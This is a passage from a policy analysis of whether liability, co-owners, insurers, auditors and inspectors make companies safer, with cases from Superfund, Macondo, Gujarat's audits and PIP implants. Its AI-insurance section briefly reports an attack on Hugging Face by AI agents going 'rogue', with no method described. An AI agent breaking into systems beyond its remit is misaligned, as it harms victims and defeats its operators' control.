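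### What owners do when they can no longer be made to pay

A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling gave researchers a rare chance to isolate the effect of liability. It concerned the Superfund law of 1980, which requires the owners and operators of a contaminated site to pay for its clean-up, which costs $43 million on average.

Many polluting plants belong to subsidiaries, which are companies owned by a parent company. If a subsidiary can't afford the clean-up, the parent normally doesn't have to pay, because limited liability protects shareholders. But the Superfund law also applied to "operators" and didn't define the word. In some regions, appeal courts made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to control it. Courts elsewhere made them pay only in exceptional cases, such as fraud.

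In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent now had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form or had itself run the polluting facility. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, even active involvement in the subsidiary's general affairs wasn't enough to make a parent liable. So parents gained protection in the regions that had used broad tests, while little changed in the others. Each group of regions had about half of the plants in the EPA's records. Parents couldn't easily choose a friendlier court, because the EPA usually sued where the plant was.

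Suppose a subsidiary is worth $20 million, and $3 million of new equipment would lower the chance of a $43 million clean-up by ten percentage points. (Only the $43 million is a real figure.) A parent that has to pay the whole bill saves an expected $4.3 million, so it buys the equipment. After the ruling, the parent can lose at most the $20 million subsidiary. The equipment now saves the parent an expected $2 million, which is less than its price, so the parent doesn't buy it. The public would have to cover the other $23 million of a clean-up.

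Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested whether parents behaved like this. They used records from 1994 to 2003 for 6,953 parents, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They mainly compared plants with the same parent in regions where the ruling had increased protection and regions where it hadn't. Toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5% to 9% where parents had gained protection.

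The plants didn't produce noticeably more or hire more people. The share of records showing steps to make production cleaner, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15% to 17%. The increase in pollution came from subsidiaries with weak credit scores, which were the least able to pay for a clean-up.

Several checks support Akey and Appel's explanation. If local conditions had caused the increase in pollution, it should also have appeared at plants without a parent company, but it didn't. Air and water pollution, which the Superfund law barely covered in practice, didn't clearly rise either. Shares of the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% around the court hearing, though they didn't move in response to the ruling itself. Investors apparently expected to profit from the change, which increased pollution near the plants.

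The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so Akey and Appel added one to each figure before taking its logarithm. Their estimate of 5% to 9% is relative to the average of those logarithms, not to the average number of pounds. *Count (and count-like) data in finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that this common technique gives results that have no natural interpretation and can even have the wrong direction. The direction seems fairly reliable here, because pollution also rose among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling, and ground pollution grew as a share of these plants' total emissions.

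### Why the results differ

The *Bestfoods* ruling changed who would pay for a clean-up, but not the parent companies' products, customers or shareholders. In the other studies, several things changed at once, but we can still ask who bears the cost in each when safety gets worse.

| Change | Effect on safety | Who bears the cost when safety slips |
|---|---|---|
| Private equity buys listed companies (Cohn and colleagues) | Injuries fell 11–15% | Workers, and the owner through lost work time, claims and fines |
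| Utilities sell reactors (Hausman; Lei and Tsai) | No worse, perhaps better | The owner, when the reactor stops |
| Private equity buys nursing homes (Gupta and colleagues) | Mortality rose 11% | Mostly patients |
| Private equity buys hospitals (Kannan and colleagues) | Harm in hospital rose 25% | Mostly patients |
| Listed companies buy coal mines (Gilje and Wittry) | Worse | Miners, and the owner in part |
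| Parents gain protection from clean-up costs (Akey and Appel) | Ground pollution rose 5–9% | Neighbours and the public |

Outside owners mostly did better on safety where poor safety quickly cost them money. In the buyout study, companies whose injury rates fell most were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private-equity firm to sell. A nursing home that employs fewer nurses saves on wages every day, and may lose little income if new patients keep arriving. Coal mines fit this pattern less well, because an accident can stop production there too. Hospitals can also be sued, so the industries differ only in degree.

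Outside owners may be more likely to improve safety when customers can judge it. Restaurants' health ratings improved after private-equity takeovers, according to a study by Bernstein and Sheen that Cohn and colleagues cite. The study compared them with franchised restaurants, whose kitchens the new owner couldn't control as closely. Diners can avoid a dirty restaurant, but a confused patient's family can't easily tell whether a nursing home has enough nurses at night. Electricity customers can't judge a reactor's safety either, yet reactors were no less safe after they were sold. Visible quality seems to help, but an owner who loses money from a fault has a reason to fix it even if customers never notice.

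How long owners hold their shares explains some of the rest. In the buyout study, injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed before the buyout and whose big shareholders had traded often. A former private-equity executive told the researchers that his firm sometimes planned for profits to fall for two years after a takeover, which a listed company could hardly do. The findings on coal mines and profit forecasts also suggest that this matters, as does part of the *Bestfoods* study, where the rise in pollution was nearly three times as large at plants with listed parents as at other plants. Akey and Appel link that difference to executives whose pay rises when the share price swings more widely.

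But patience can't be the whole explanation, because private-equity firms bought both the factories and the nursing homes. A longer horizon makes a profit-seeking owner more careful only if safety pays off before the owner sells. The companies that the pension fund targeted cut their pollution even though doing so seems to have cost them money, and the fund wanted cleaner plants for their own sake.

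Debt may also matter. Injuries fell less after takeovers that added more debt, although that result is statistically weak. After takeovers of nursing homes, interest payments rose by about 325% and rents by 75%, according to a summary of the 2021 draft written by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns against the industry's practices. Higher bills leave a home with less to spend on nurses. But most of the takeovers in the injury study also added debt, and injuries still fell on average.

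## Do partners, peers and insurers who share the losses prevent accidents?

Anyone who must help pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, even if somebody else runs the operation. This applies to co-owners of an oil well, insurers, and nuclear companies, which by law pay for one another's accidents. These groups differ in how much they can find out about a risk and what they can do about it.

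### The co-owners of the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and 3.19 million barrels of oil entered the Gulf, the largest spill in American waters. BP ran the operation and owned 65% of the well. The American oil company Anadarko owned 25%, and the Japanese-owned company MOEX owned 10%.

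Several mistakes that led to the blowout had saved the owners money, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015). BP saved about $1.5 million by skipping a cement test and about $10 million by using an unsuitable material to separate fluids in the well. It also misread a pressure test and so avoided a $2 million cement repair. Anadarko's quarter of these savings was about $3.4 million.

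In 2011 Anadarko paid BP $4 billion to settle their dispute over the costs of the spill, and it later received a $159.5 million penalty. It lost more than 1,200 times what it had saved. Paying for the precautions would have been worth it for Anadarko if they had lowered the chance of a blowout by one in 1,200. MOEX agreed to pay BP about $1.1 billion (Claims Journal, 2012) and reached a $90 million settlement with the government (Department of Justice, *Moex Offshore Agrees to $90 Million Partial Settlement of Liability*).

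The partners had plenty of reason to want BP to be careful, but their contract gave BP the "exclusive right and duty" to run operations and left them no power to direct it. Judge Carl Barbier ruled that Anadarko, one of the partners, wasn't negligent, because any information it had access to didn't oblige it to step in. He also excluded evidence about what Anadarko knew, so the trial couldn't show whether a watchful partner would have spotted the danger.

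Even a partner with a veto might not have prevented the blowout. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling blamed "a series of missteps and oversights and an overall failure of management". BP had more to lose than its partners. Its share of the savings was about $8.8 million, and it later agreed to a civil penalty of $5.5 billion. Managers who don't expect a disaster won't give its cost much weight, and a partner who relies on their reports may be just as optimistic.

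The government wanted Anadarko to pay well over $1 billion in penalties. Barbier set the penalty at $50 a barrel, 4.5% of the maximum, according to *Passive Owner Fined Nearly $160MM for DWH Spill* (2015) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Before Macondo, the government had almost never sought penalties from owners who didn't run the operation, according to the firm's *BP Has Settled Its Clean Water Act Penalty Claims* (2015). Anadarko therefore had little reason to expect one when it invested.

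Anadarko argued that a heavy penalty would make minority partners demand a larger role in drilling, which might complicate safety decisions. Carrier Management (2015) reported that Barbier rejected this and said the penalty might instead encourage them to "avoid investing with careless operators". If he is right, partners can improve safety by making it harder for careless companies to raise money, but only if they can recognise those companies before investing. Barbier was predicting this effect, and the case did not measure it.

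### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it might propose a self-regulatory body for oil companies, modeled on the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

American nuclear companies fund INPO, which they set up in 1979 after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant and scores each site from 1 (best) to 4. It keeps the results confidential, and usually leaves out a plant's name when it shares lessons from that plant with others. Staff may speak more openly to reviewers as a result, but people who live near a plant can't find out how it scored.

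INPO can't fine anyone, so it relies on pressure from the rest of the industry. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, describes how the companies gave INPO "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members" because they recognised that any one company's actions affect them all.

Part of the reason is the Price-Anderson Act. Each operator buys insurance for its own reactors, and if an accident costs more than that insurance pays, every operator in the country must contribute up to a fixed amount for each of its reactors. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact". If the limit were $150 million per reactor, a company with two reactors could owe $300 million for an accident at another company's plant.

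Sharing the bill gives companies a reason to watch one another, but it weakens each company's own reason to take care. In the example, the owner of the failed reactor would pay no more into the $15 billion pool than the owner of any other reactor, so the others would bear most of the compensation. The owner would still have a strong incentive to prevent an accident, because it would lose its plant. Price-Anderson also limits the operators' total liability, so outsiders would still bear any damage beyond that limit. The companies may fear the public reaction more than the bill, since another meltdown could lead politicians to close well-run plants too.

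The political scientist Joseph Rees described this shared predicament in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book about INPO. He argued that INPO had made plants safer, largely because chief executives cared what their peers thought of them. At private meetings, INPO showed the executives how their plants compared.

Rees also thought that INPO's peer pressure needed the regulator's backing to work. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left.

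Insurance may give INPO more influence over nuclear plants. Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and INPO's scores reportedly affect premiums. Without figures for the premium discounts, it is hard to tell whether they motivate plants much compared with the embarrassment of a bad score.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Fewer breakdowns explain only part of the rise, because refuelling also became faster, and output is at best an indirect measure of accident risk. INPO's leaders told the oil spill commission that self-regulation had transformed safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI,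 gives INPO only part of the credit for two decades of progress, along with the companies, the NRC and the NRC's closer focus on the largest risks.

Researchers can't easily separate these causes. INPO covers the whole industry, so they have no similar American plants outside it to compare. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and many reactors later changed owners. The two bodies' work also overlapped. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in 1991 that the NRC could read INPO's evaluations but didn't appear to use them in place of its own inspections. However, the NRC sometimes didn't warn plants about a safety problem because INPO had already done so.

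The two bodies together did not remove every weakness either. In a review of American plants in 2010, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a longtime critic of the NRC, found continuing equipment problems and worker errors. Serious events often began with a fault that plant staff had noticed but misdiagnosed or left unrepaired.

### Can insurers do a regulator's job?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in a short Cato Institute version of their 2012 article that insurers can often regulate behaviour better than governments can. They say officials usually know no more than anyone else about the companies they regulate, and aren't paid by results. Insurers collect large amounts of claims data to set prices. They must also compete, which a review in Jotwell identifies as central to the argument. An insurer that can tell safe clients from dangerous ones can offer the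 safe ones a better price and avoid losses on the others.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that this is overstated. Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care, a problem known as moral hazard. In their view, most of the precautions that insurers demand only limit this side effect, and insurers rarely make clients safer than they would have been without insurance. One commercial obstacle to doing more is that a client can take an insurer's expensive safety advice and then buy next year's policy from a cheaper rival.

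The best evidence on this dispute comes from underground fuel tanks at petrol stations, which can leak into water supplies. Many American states run funds that pay for the clean-up. When Michigan closed its fund, station owners had to turn to private insurers. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied the effect of such a change using 14 years of records from individual stations, and found that leaks became more than 20% less frequent.

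The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* reports that private insurance led to over 3,000 fewer tank leaks in Michigan in eight years. The average clean-up cost $125,000, so the total saving was close to $400 million. In an earlier version of the paper, Yin and colleagues explain that private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. Some of the fall could also be due to owners reporting fewer leaks, because a generous state fund encourages reporting, but closing bad tanks would have prevented some actual leaks.

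Suppose an old tank has a 4% chance of leaking each year and a new one has a 1% chance. If a leak costs $125,000 to clean up, the expected cost is $5,000 a year for the old tank and $1,250 for the new one. If an insurer charges these amounts, replacing the old tank lowers the owner's premium by $3,750 a year. The owner would get no such saving from a state fund that charges every station the same fee.

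The fuel-tank study compares private insurance with a badly priced alternative, while Abraham and Schwarcz's claim concerns companies with no insurance, so they could accept the study's result without changing their minds. If the owner in the example had no insurance and could afford the whole clean-up, replacing the tank would also save an expected $3,750 a year.

But many small owners couldn't afford it. If the station is worth only $50,000, its owner can lose no more than that, and a new tank saves the owner just $1,500 a year. If replacing the tank costs $3,000 a year, an uninsured owner would keep the old one, but an owner with properly priced insurance would replace it. This limit on what owners can lose is the problem Shavell identified with lawsuits, and *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that it undermines fines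 too. Companies also ignore rules that tell them to take precautions, but insurance can still work.

Shavell's condition for compulsory insurance is that the insurer can observe how careful its client is. This is easy with fuel tanks, because an insurer can learn a tank's age and type from a form and use data on thousands of past leaks to set the premium.

### What AI developers could insure in 2026

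The largest AI developers buy ordinary business insurance, including general liability and cyber policies, but little cover for risks specific to AI. By October 2025 OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses with no upper limit.

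George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters for an article carried by Hindustan Times that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. But insurers have few past claims to base a price on, and the systems keep changing.

Specialist policies from Munich Re, Armilla AI and AXA XL cover losses from problems such as a model's poor performance, false answers and intellectual property infringement, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies apply only to a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. Such exclusions could make a policy much less valuable to a developer of large language models.

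The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under general business policies that don't mention AI. Insurers can now add standard exclusions written by the data company Verisk. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI, and two narrower versions remove only some of this cover, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Few policies contained AI exclusions by late 2026, despite thousands of filings with state regulators. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will recommend clients find another insurer if theirs imposes the exclusions.

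The July attack on Hugging Face shows how uncertain insurance cover is for attacks by AI agents. According to the law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a victim's cyber policy may well pay for such an attack, because these policies typically cover a break-in whoever carries it out. But the developer's cyber policy won't automatically cover damage that its agents do to someone else, and its professional liability policy generally requires an allegation that the developer itself did something wrong.

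Whether insurance improves safety depends largely on whether insurers ask developers to do anything differently in return for cover. Some insurers test AI products before insuring them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, goes further and links insurance to a security and reliability standard for AI agents. It has raised $40 million, according to Neely (2026) in *AIUC $40m*. Neely argues that premiums will discipline companies faster than government frameworks will.

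Other conditions are still proposals. After the Hugging Face attack, lawyers suggested in Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* that insurers ask whether a named person is responsible for each autonomous system and what stops it from reaching systems it shouldn't. Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* predicts that insurers will refuse or reduce cover for companies that don't monitor their systems continuously. No insurer appears to have said publicly that it made a frontier developer change how it tests or releases a model.

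The small policy limits make such a demand unlikely to succeed. Suppose insurers have $300 million at risk, and a delay for more testing would lower by one percentage point the chance of an accident that uses up the whole policy. The delay would save them an expected $3 million, so they could offer a discount of about that much, but in the model we used earlier, the delay costs the developer $20 billion. A start-up whose customers won't buy from an uninsured company has much more reason to accept an insurer's terms.

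Insurance for directors and executives may give insurers more influence, because it protects their own money. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse this cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. The threat might make executives fix problems sooner, but also make them less keen to have problems written down.

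Many people who want a larger AI insurance market mainly want to speed up the use of AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government measures to make insurance "an accelerator, not a brake". Some industry officials want the US government to cover part of developers' liabilities. If the government charged every developer the same fee, the scheme would have the same flaw as the state fuel-tank funds, because developers would pay no less for taking more care.

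## Do third-party audits change what companies do?

An auditor, unlike an insurer, usually doesn't lose money when it misjudges a client. An audit can therefore make a company safer only if the auditor reports faults honestly and somebody acts on the report. Many auditors depend on the company they check for their next contract. The randomised trial mentioned earlier, with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when auditors don't depend on the company in this way.

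### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court ordered yearly environmental audits of the factories most likely to pollute. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

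The written rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for filing a false report. The regulator could close a plant that filed no report at all.

But the plants chose and paid the auditors, so they could shop around for a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill cost roughly $800. An auditor who took every reading would often have lost money, so some probably made readings up. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

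### What the trial changed and what it found

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They entered all 473 eligible plants, mostly textile mills, from two heavily polluted regions in a lottery that put about half of them into the new system for 2009 and 2010. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

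Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at plants that had hired their own auditors, to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust in chimney gases), but the colleges found that only 41% were. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

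Auditors seem to have favoured numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Their particulate readings clustered just below the limit, while the colleges' readings were much more spread out.

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new system | 39% | 14% |

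The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Some false reporting remained, as the gap in the bottom row of the table shows. Better auditors don't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants that hadn't hired them than at plants that had.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Plants in the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a typical plant would still have been far above it.

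Duflo and colleagues found a clear fall only in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The research network J-PAL overstates the effect on air in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollution.

The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limits was about 57% at plants in the old system and 60% at plants in the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. This is probably because the regulator's penalties made an honest report much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit. When the regulator found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

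The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty, because part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

In both groups, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year. Among those that did file, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant, perhaps because very dirty plants under the old system avoided filing. The main result includes plants whether or not they filed, so it doesn't have this problem.

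Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Which changes mattered

The trial had too few plants to test each change separately, so it tested them as a package. Its results therefore can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee or the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers if there were no repeat readings, and lenient auditors would still win more business without random assignment.

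Bonuses for accurate auditing began a year after the other changes, which gives some separate evidence of their effect. When they began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported jumped at plants in the new system but not at the others. The start date wasn't chosen by lottery, however, so something else may have changed at the same time. The bonus also looks too small to work alone. The best-paid auditors earned only about $350 more per audit than the worst-paid, and a plant facing closure could easily have offered more than that for a false report. Repeat readings raise the bribe a plant would have to offer, because an auditor who takes it may be caught and lose future work.

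gulzar05 (2015), a blog on Indian policy, questions whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than ones a factory picks for itself. It calls the old system a "straw-man" and points out that some Indian states already assign auditors at random for small building projects. The objection has some force as a criticism of what the trial taught economists. But companies around the world hire their own auditors, so the old system is a fair comparison for most of them. The trial also measured pollution, and common sense alone couldn't have told us whether more honest reports would reduce it.

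Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees for its audits in 2015, and the regulator's software now picks the auditors. But as of 2019, officials were still checking the reports at their desks instead of sending experts to repeat readings, according to 3ie. We can't tell from the trial how well the system works without those visits. Officials in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme but didn't change their own.

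The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that also require random assignment of auditors but leave the fees to later guidelines. The same rules describe audits that a project's own developer assigns, so it isn't clear how widely random assignment will apply. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

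### Factory audits for global brands

Many multinational companies use private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large auditing firm had carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries.

Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary of the research, reports that auditors with more training in auditing found more violations, but that those with higher educational qualifications didn't find significantly more.

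Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors concentrate on the problems they already know about and grow friendly with the managers. Auditors and payers were not randomly assigned to factories, so some of the differences could come from the factories themselves. For example, a supplier with good working conditions may be more willing to pay for its own audit. Still, the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat trial, which used random assignment.

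Counting violations shows how thorough auditors are, but not whether factories become safer. In 2012 a factory in Pakistan burned down weeks after auditors certified that it met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Hundreds of workers died, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. The standard allows neither, and although managers can unlock a door for an auditor's visit, barred windows are harder to hide.

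Even when auditors find a fault, someone has to pay to fix it. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,100 factory workers, many global retailers signed a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural repairs at their suppliers' factories. They signed because of intense public pressure, not because an audit had warned them.

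### A melon farm with 96 points out of 100

In July 2011 a subcontractor for the auditing company PrimusLabs audited the packing shed at Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado. The subcontractor spent about four hours at the farm and gave it 96 points out of 100, according to Food Safety News' *Letter From The Editor* (2011). An outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterial infection, began days later, Garry reported in the trade press. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced the outbreak to conditions in the shed.

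Lin's *Challenges to Third-Party Food Safety Audits and Certification* (2013) reports that the outbreak spread across 28 states and killed 33 people. Jensen Farms later pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges.

The auditor had inspected the right site, so a narrow choice of site doesn't explain the failure. *Congress Slams Third-party Food Facility Audits* (Gaffney, 2012) reports that congressional investigators found the auditors either didn't know the FDA's food safety guidance or ignored it. The FDA didn't regulate these auditors at the time.

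KUNC's *Little Accountability In Food Safety Audits* (2012) explains that retailers such as Walmart and Kroger required the food safety audits, but the growers paid for them. The law professors Lytton and McAllister point out in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (2014) that suppliers want the cheapest certificate they can get, which rewards auditors for being less rigorous.

Audits mainly help buyers limit their legal liability, according to Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third-Party Food Safety Audits* (2014). A shop can show a court a certificate from a careless auditor or a careful one, so a shop concerned with liability has less reason to object to careless audits than one trying to prevent illness. The same article argues that food is probably safer when producers follow the standards. If so, the audit system can do some good in ordinary cases and still fail badly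 at a farm like this one.

Doering, a lawyer who reviewed Lytton and McAllister's work, recommends that food companies also test for microbes and employ people who can judge an auditor's report. Laboratory tests of the equipment in the shed might have found bacteria that inspectors could not see.

### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the approved gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

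The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified that PIP met the European rules. TÜV was a notified body, an outside organisation that checks whether medical devices and their makers comply with those rules. PIP itself had commissioned the assessment (Taylor Wessing, 2017). TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and had never included checking the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

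Court rulings conflicted on whether TÜV should have noticed the fraud. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but ruled against it in 2021 in a case covering more than 13,000 women. In the 2021 ruling, the court pointed to an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants PIP had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

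The judges had in mind a simple check of whether a manufacturer bought enough approved gel for the implants it made. Suppose it makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each (invented figures), so it needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes from the approved supplier, the other 20 tonnes came from somewhere else. An auditor who inspects only the factory's written procedures could miss this.

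German courts ruled in TÜV's favour in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). TÜV says a notified body could not have detected the fraud. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the final ruling in the French criminal case against PIP's executives recognised TÜV as a victim of their fraud.

The courts were deciding what the law required of TÜV, but a notified body can meet its legal duties and still give patients false confidence. A woman who saw that her implants were certified could reasonably have assumed that somebody had checked what was inside them. If TÜV is right about its task, the certificate did not mean that anyone had.

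### When an audit is worth having

The best-supported reform is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors, pay auditors enough to cover the work, and have someone else repeat part of it. The trial in Gujarat supports making all three changes together. The evidence for making only one is weaker, and if a central fund paid auditors too little, they could invent readings at public expense.

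Such reforms are probably still needed even though auditors want to protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in related work that Gujarat's more accurate auditors could charge more, and they think reputation may work better in industries with only a few large auditors. But they add that recent American experience suggests even a few dominant firms won't stay reliable without a regulator watching them.

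The audit also has to cover whatever could cause the harm. The PIP case suggests comparing purchases with output or testing the finished product, and the Jensen Farms case suggests following the best available guidance and taking samples. An independent auditor would not have helped much if the instructions had left out these steps.

Finally, someone with power over the company has to act on the audit's findings. Gujarat's regulator acted on them at the dirtiest plants, which cut their pollution, but it mostly took no action at plants slightly over the pollution limit.

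Assigning auditors by lottery keeps them strictly independent, but they may not understand the company. That mattered little in Gujarat, where auditors took standard readings with standard equipment. Duflo and colleagues accept that for more complicated work, such as checking a large company's accounts, it may be better to keep the same auditor for more than a year. The factory audits suggest that individual auditors report less when they return to a company they know. An audit firm could therefore stay for several years and keep its records while sending different people.

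Rules against conflicts of interest can also exclude experts. India's 2025 rules bar auditors who have ever had a financial interest in the project or who would be checking their own earlier work. A country with thousands of ordinary factories can probably still find enough auditors, but in a field with few specialists, many of the people who understand the technology may have worked for the companies that use it.

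Companies may also be less open with an auditor they didn't choose. The Indian rules partly address this by giving auditors the right to enter the site, take samples and see documents when the government assigns the audit. Most outside evaluators of AI models have no such legal right, so insisting on full independence could reduce what they get to see. Even a legal right to documents doesn't oblige engineers to volunteer their concerns, which they may be more willing to do in confidential reviews like INPO's.

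## Do government inspectors change what companies do?

A government inspector can order a company to fix a fault and punish it for refusing, which a private auditor can't. But we can't tell from ordinary inspection records whether that power makes companies safer. Inspectors often visit a workplace because of a recent accident, so the workplaces they visit look more dangerous than others. Injury rates also tend to drop back after an unusually bad year, which can make a useless visit look effective.

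### Random visits in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 that Cal/OSHA hadn't chosen. They matched each chosen firm with the one closest to it in size among the unchosen firms in the same industry and region.

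Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected firms relative to the others. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.1% to 17.7% for injuries and 8.3% to 51.3% for cost. Levine (2012) told Congress there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*).

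The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often tell employers to keep better logs, so a visit can raise the number of recorded injuries even if the workplace becomes safer. Compensation claims avoid this problem because a visit doesn't change anyone's reasons for filing one.

The study also tested the common complaint that inspections destroy jobs. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The other results were similar.

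| Outcome at inspected firms | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
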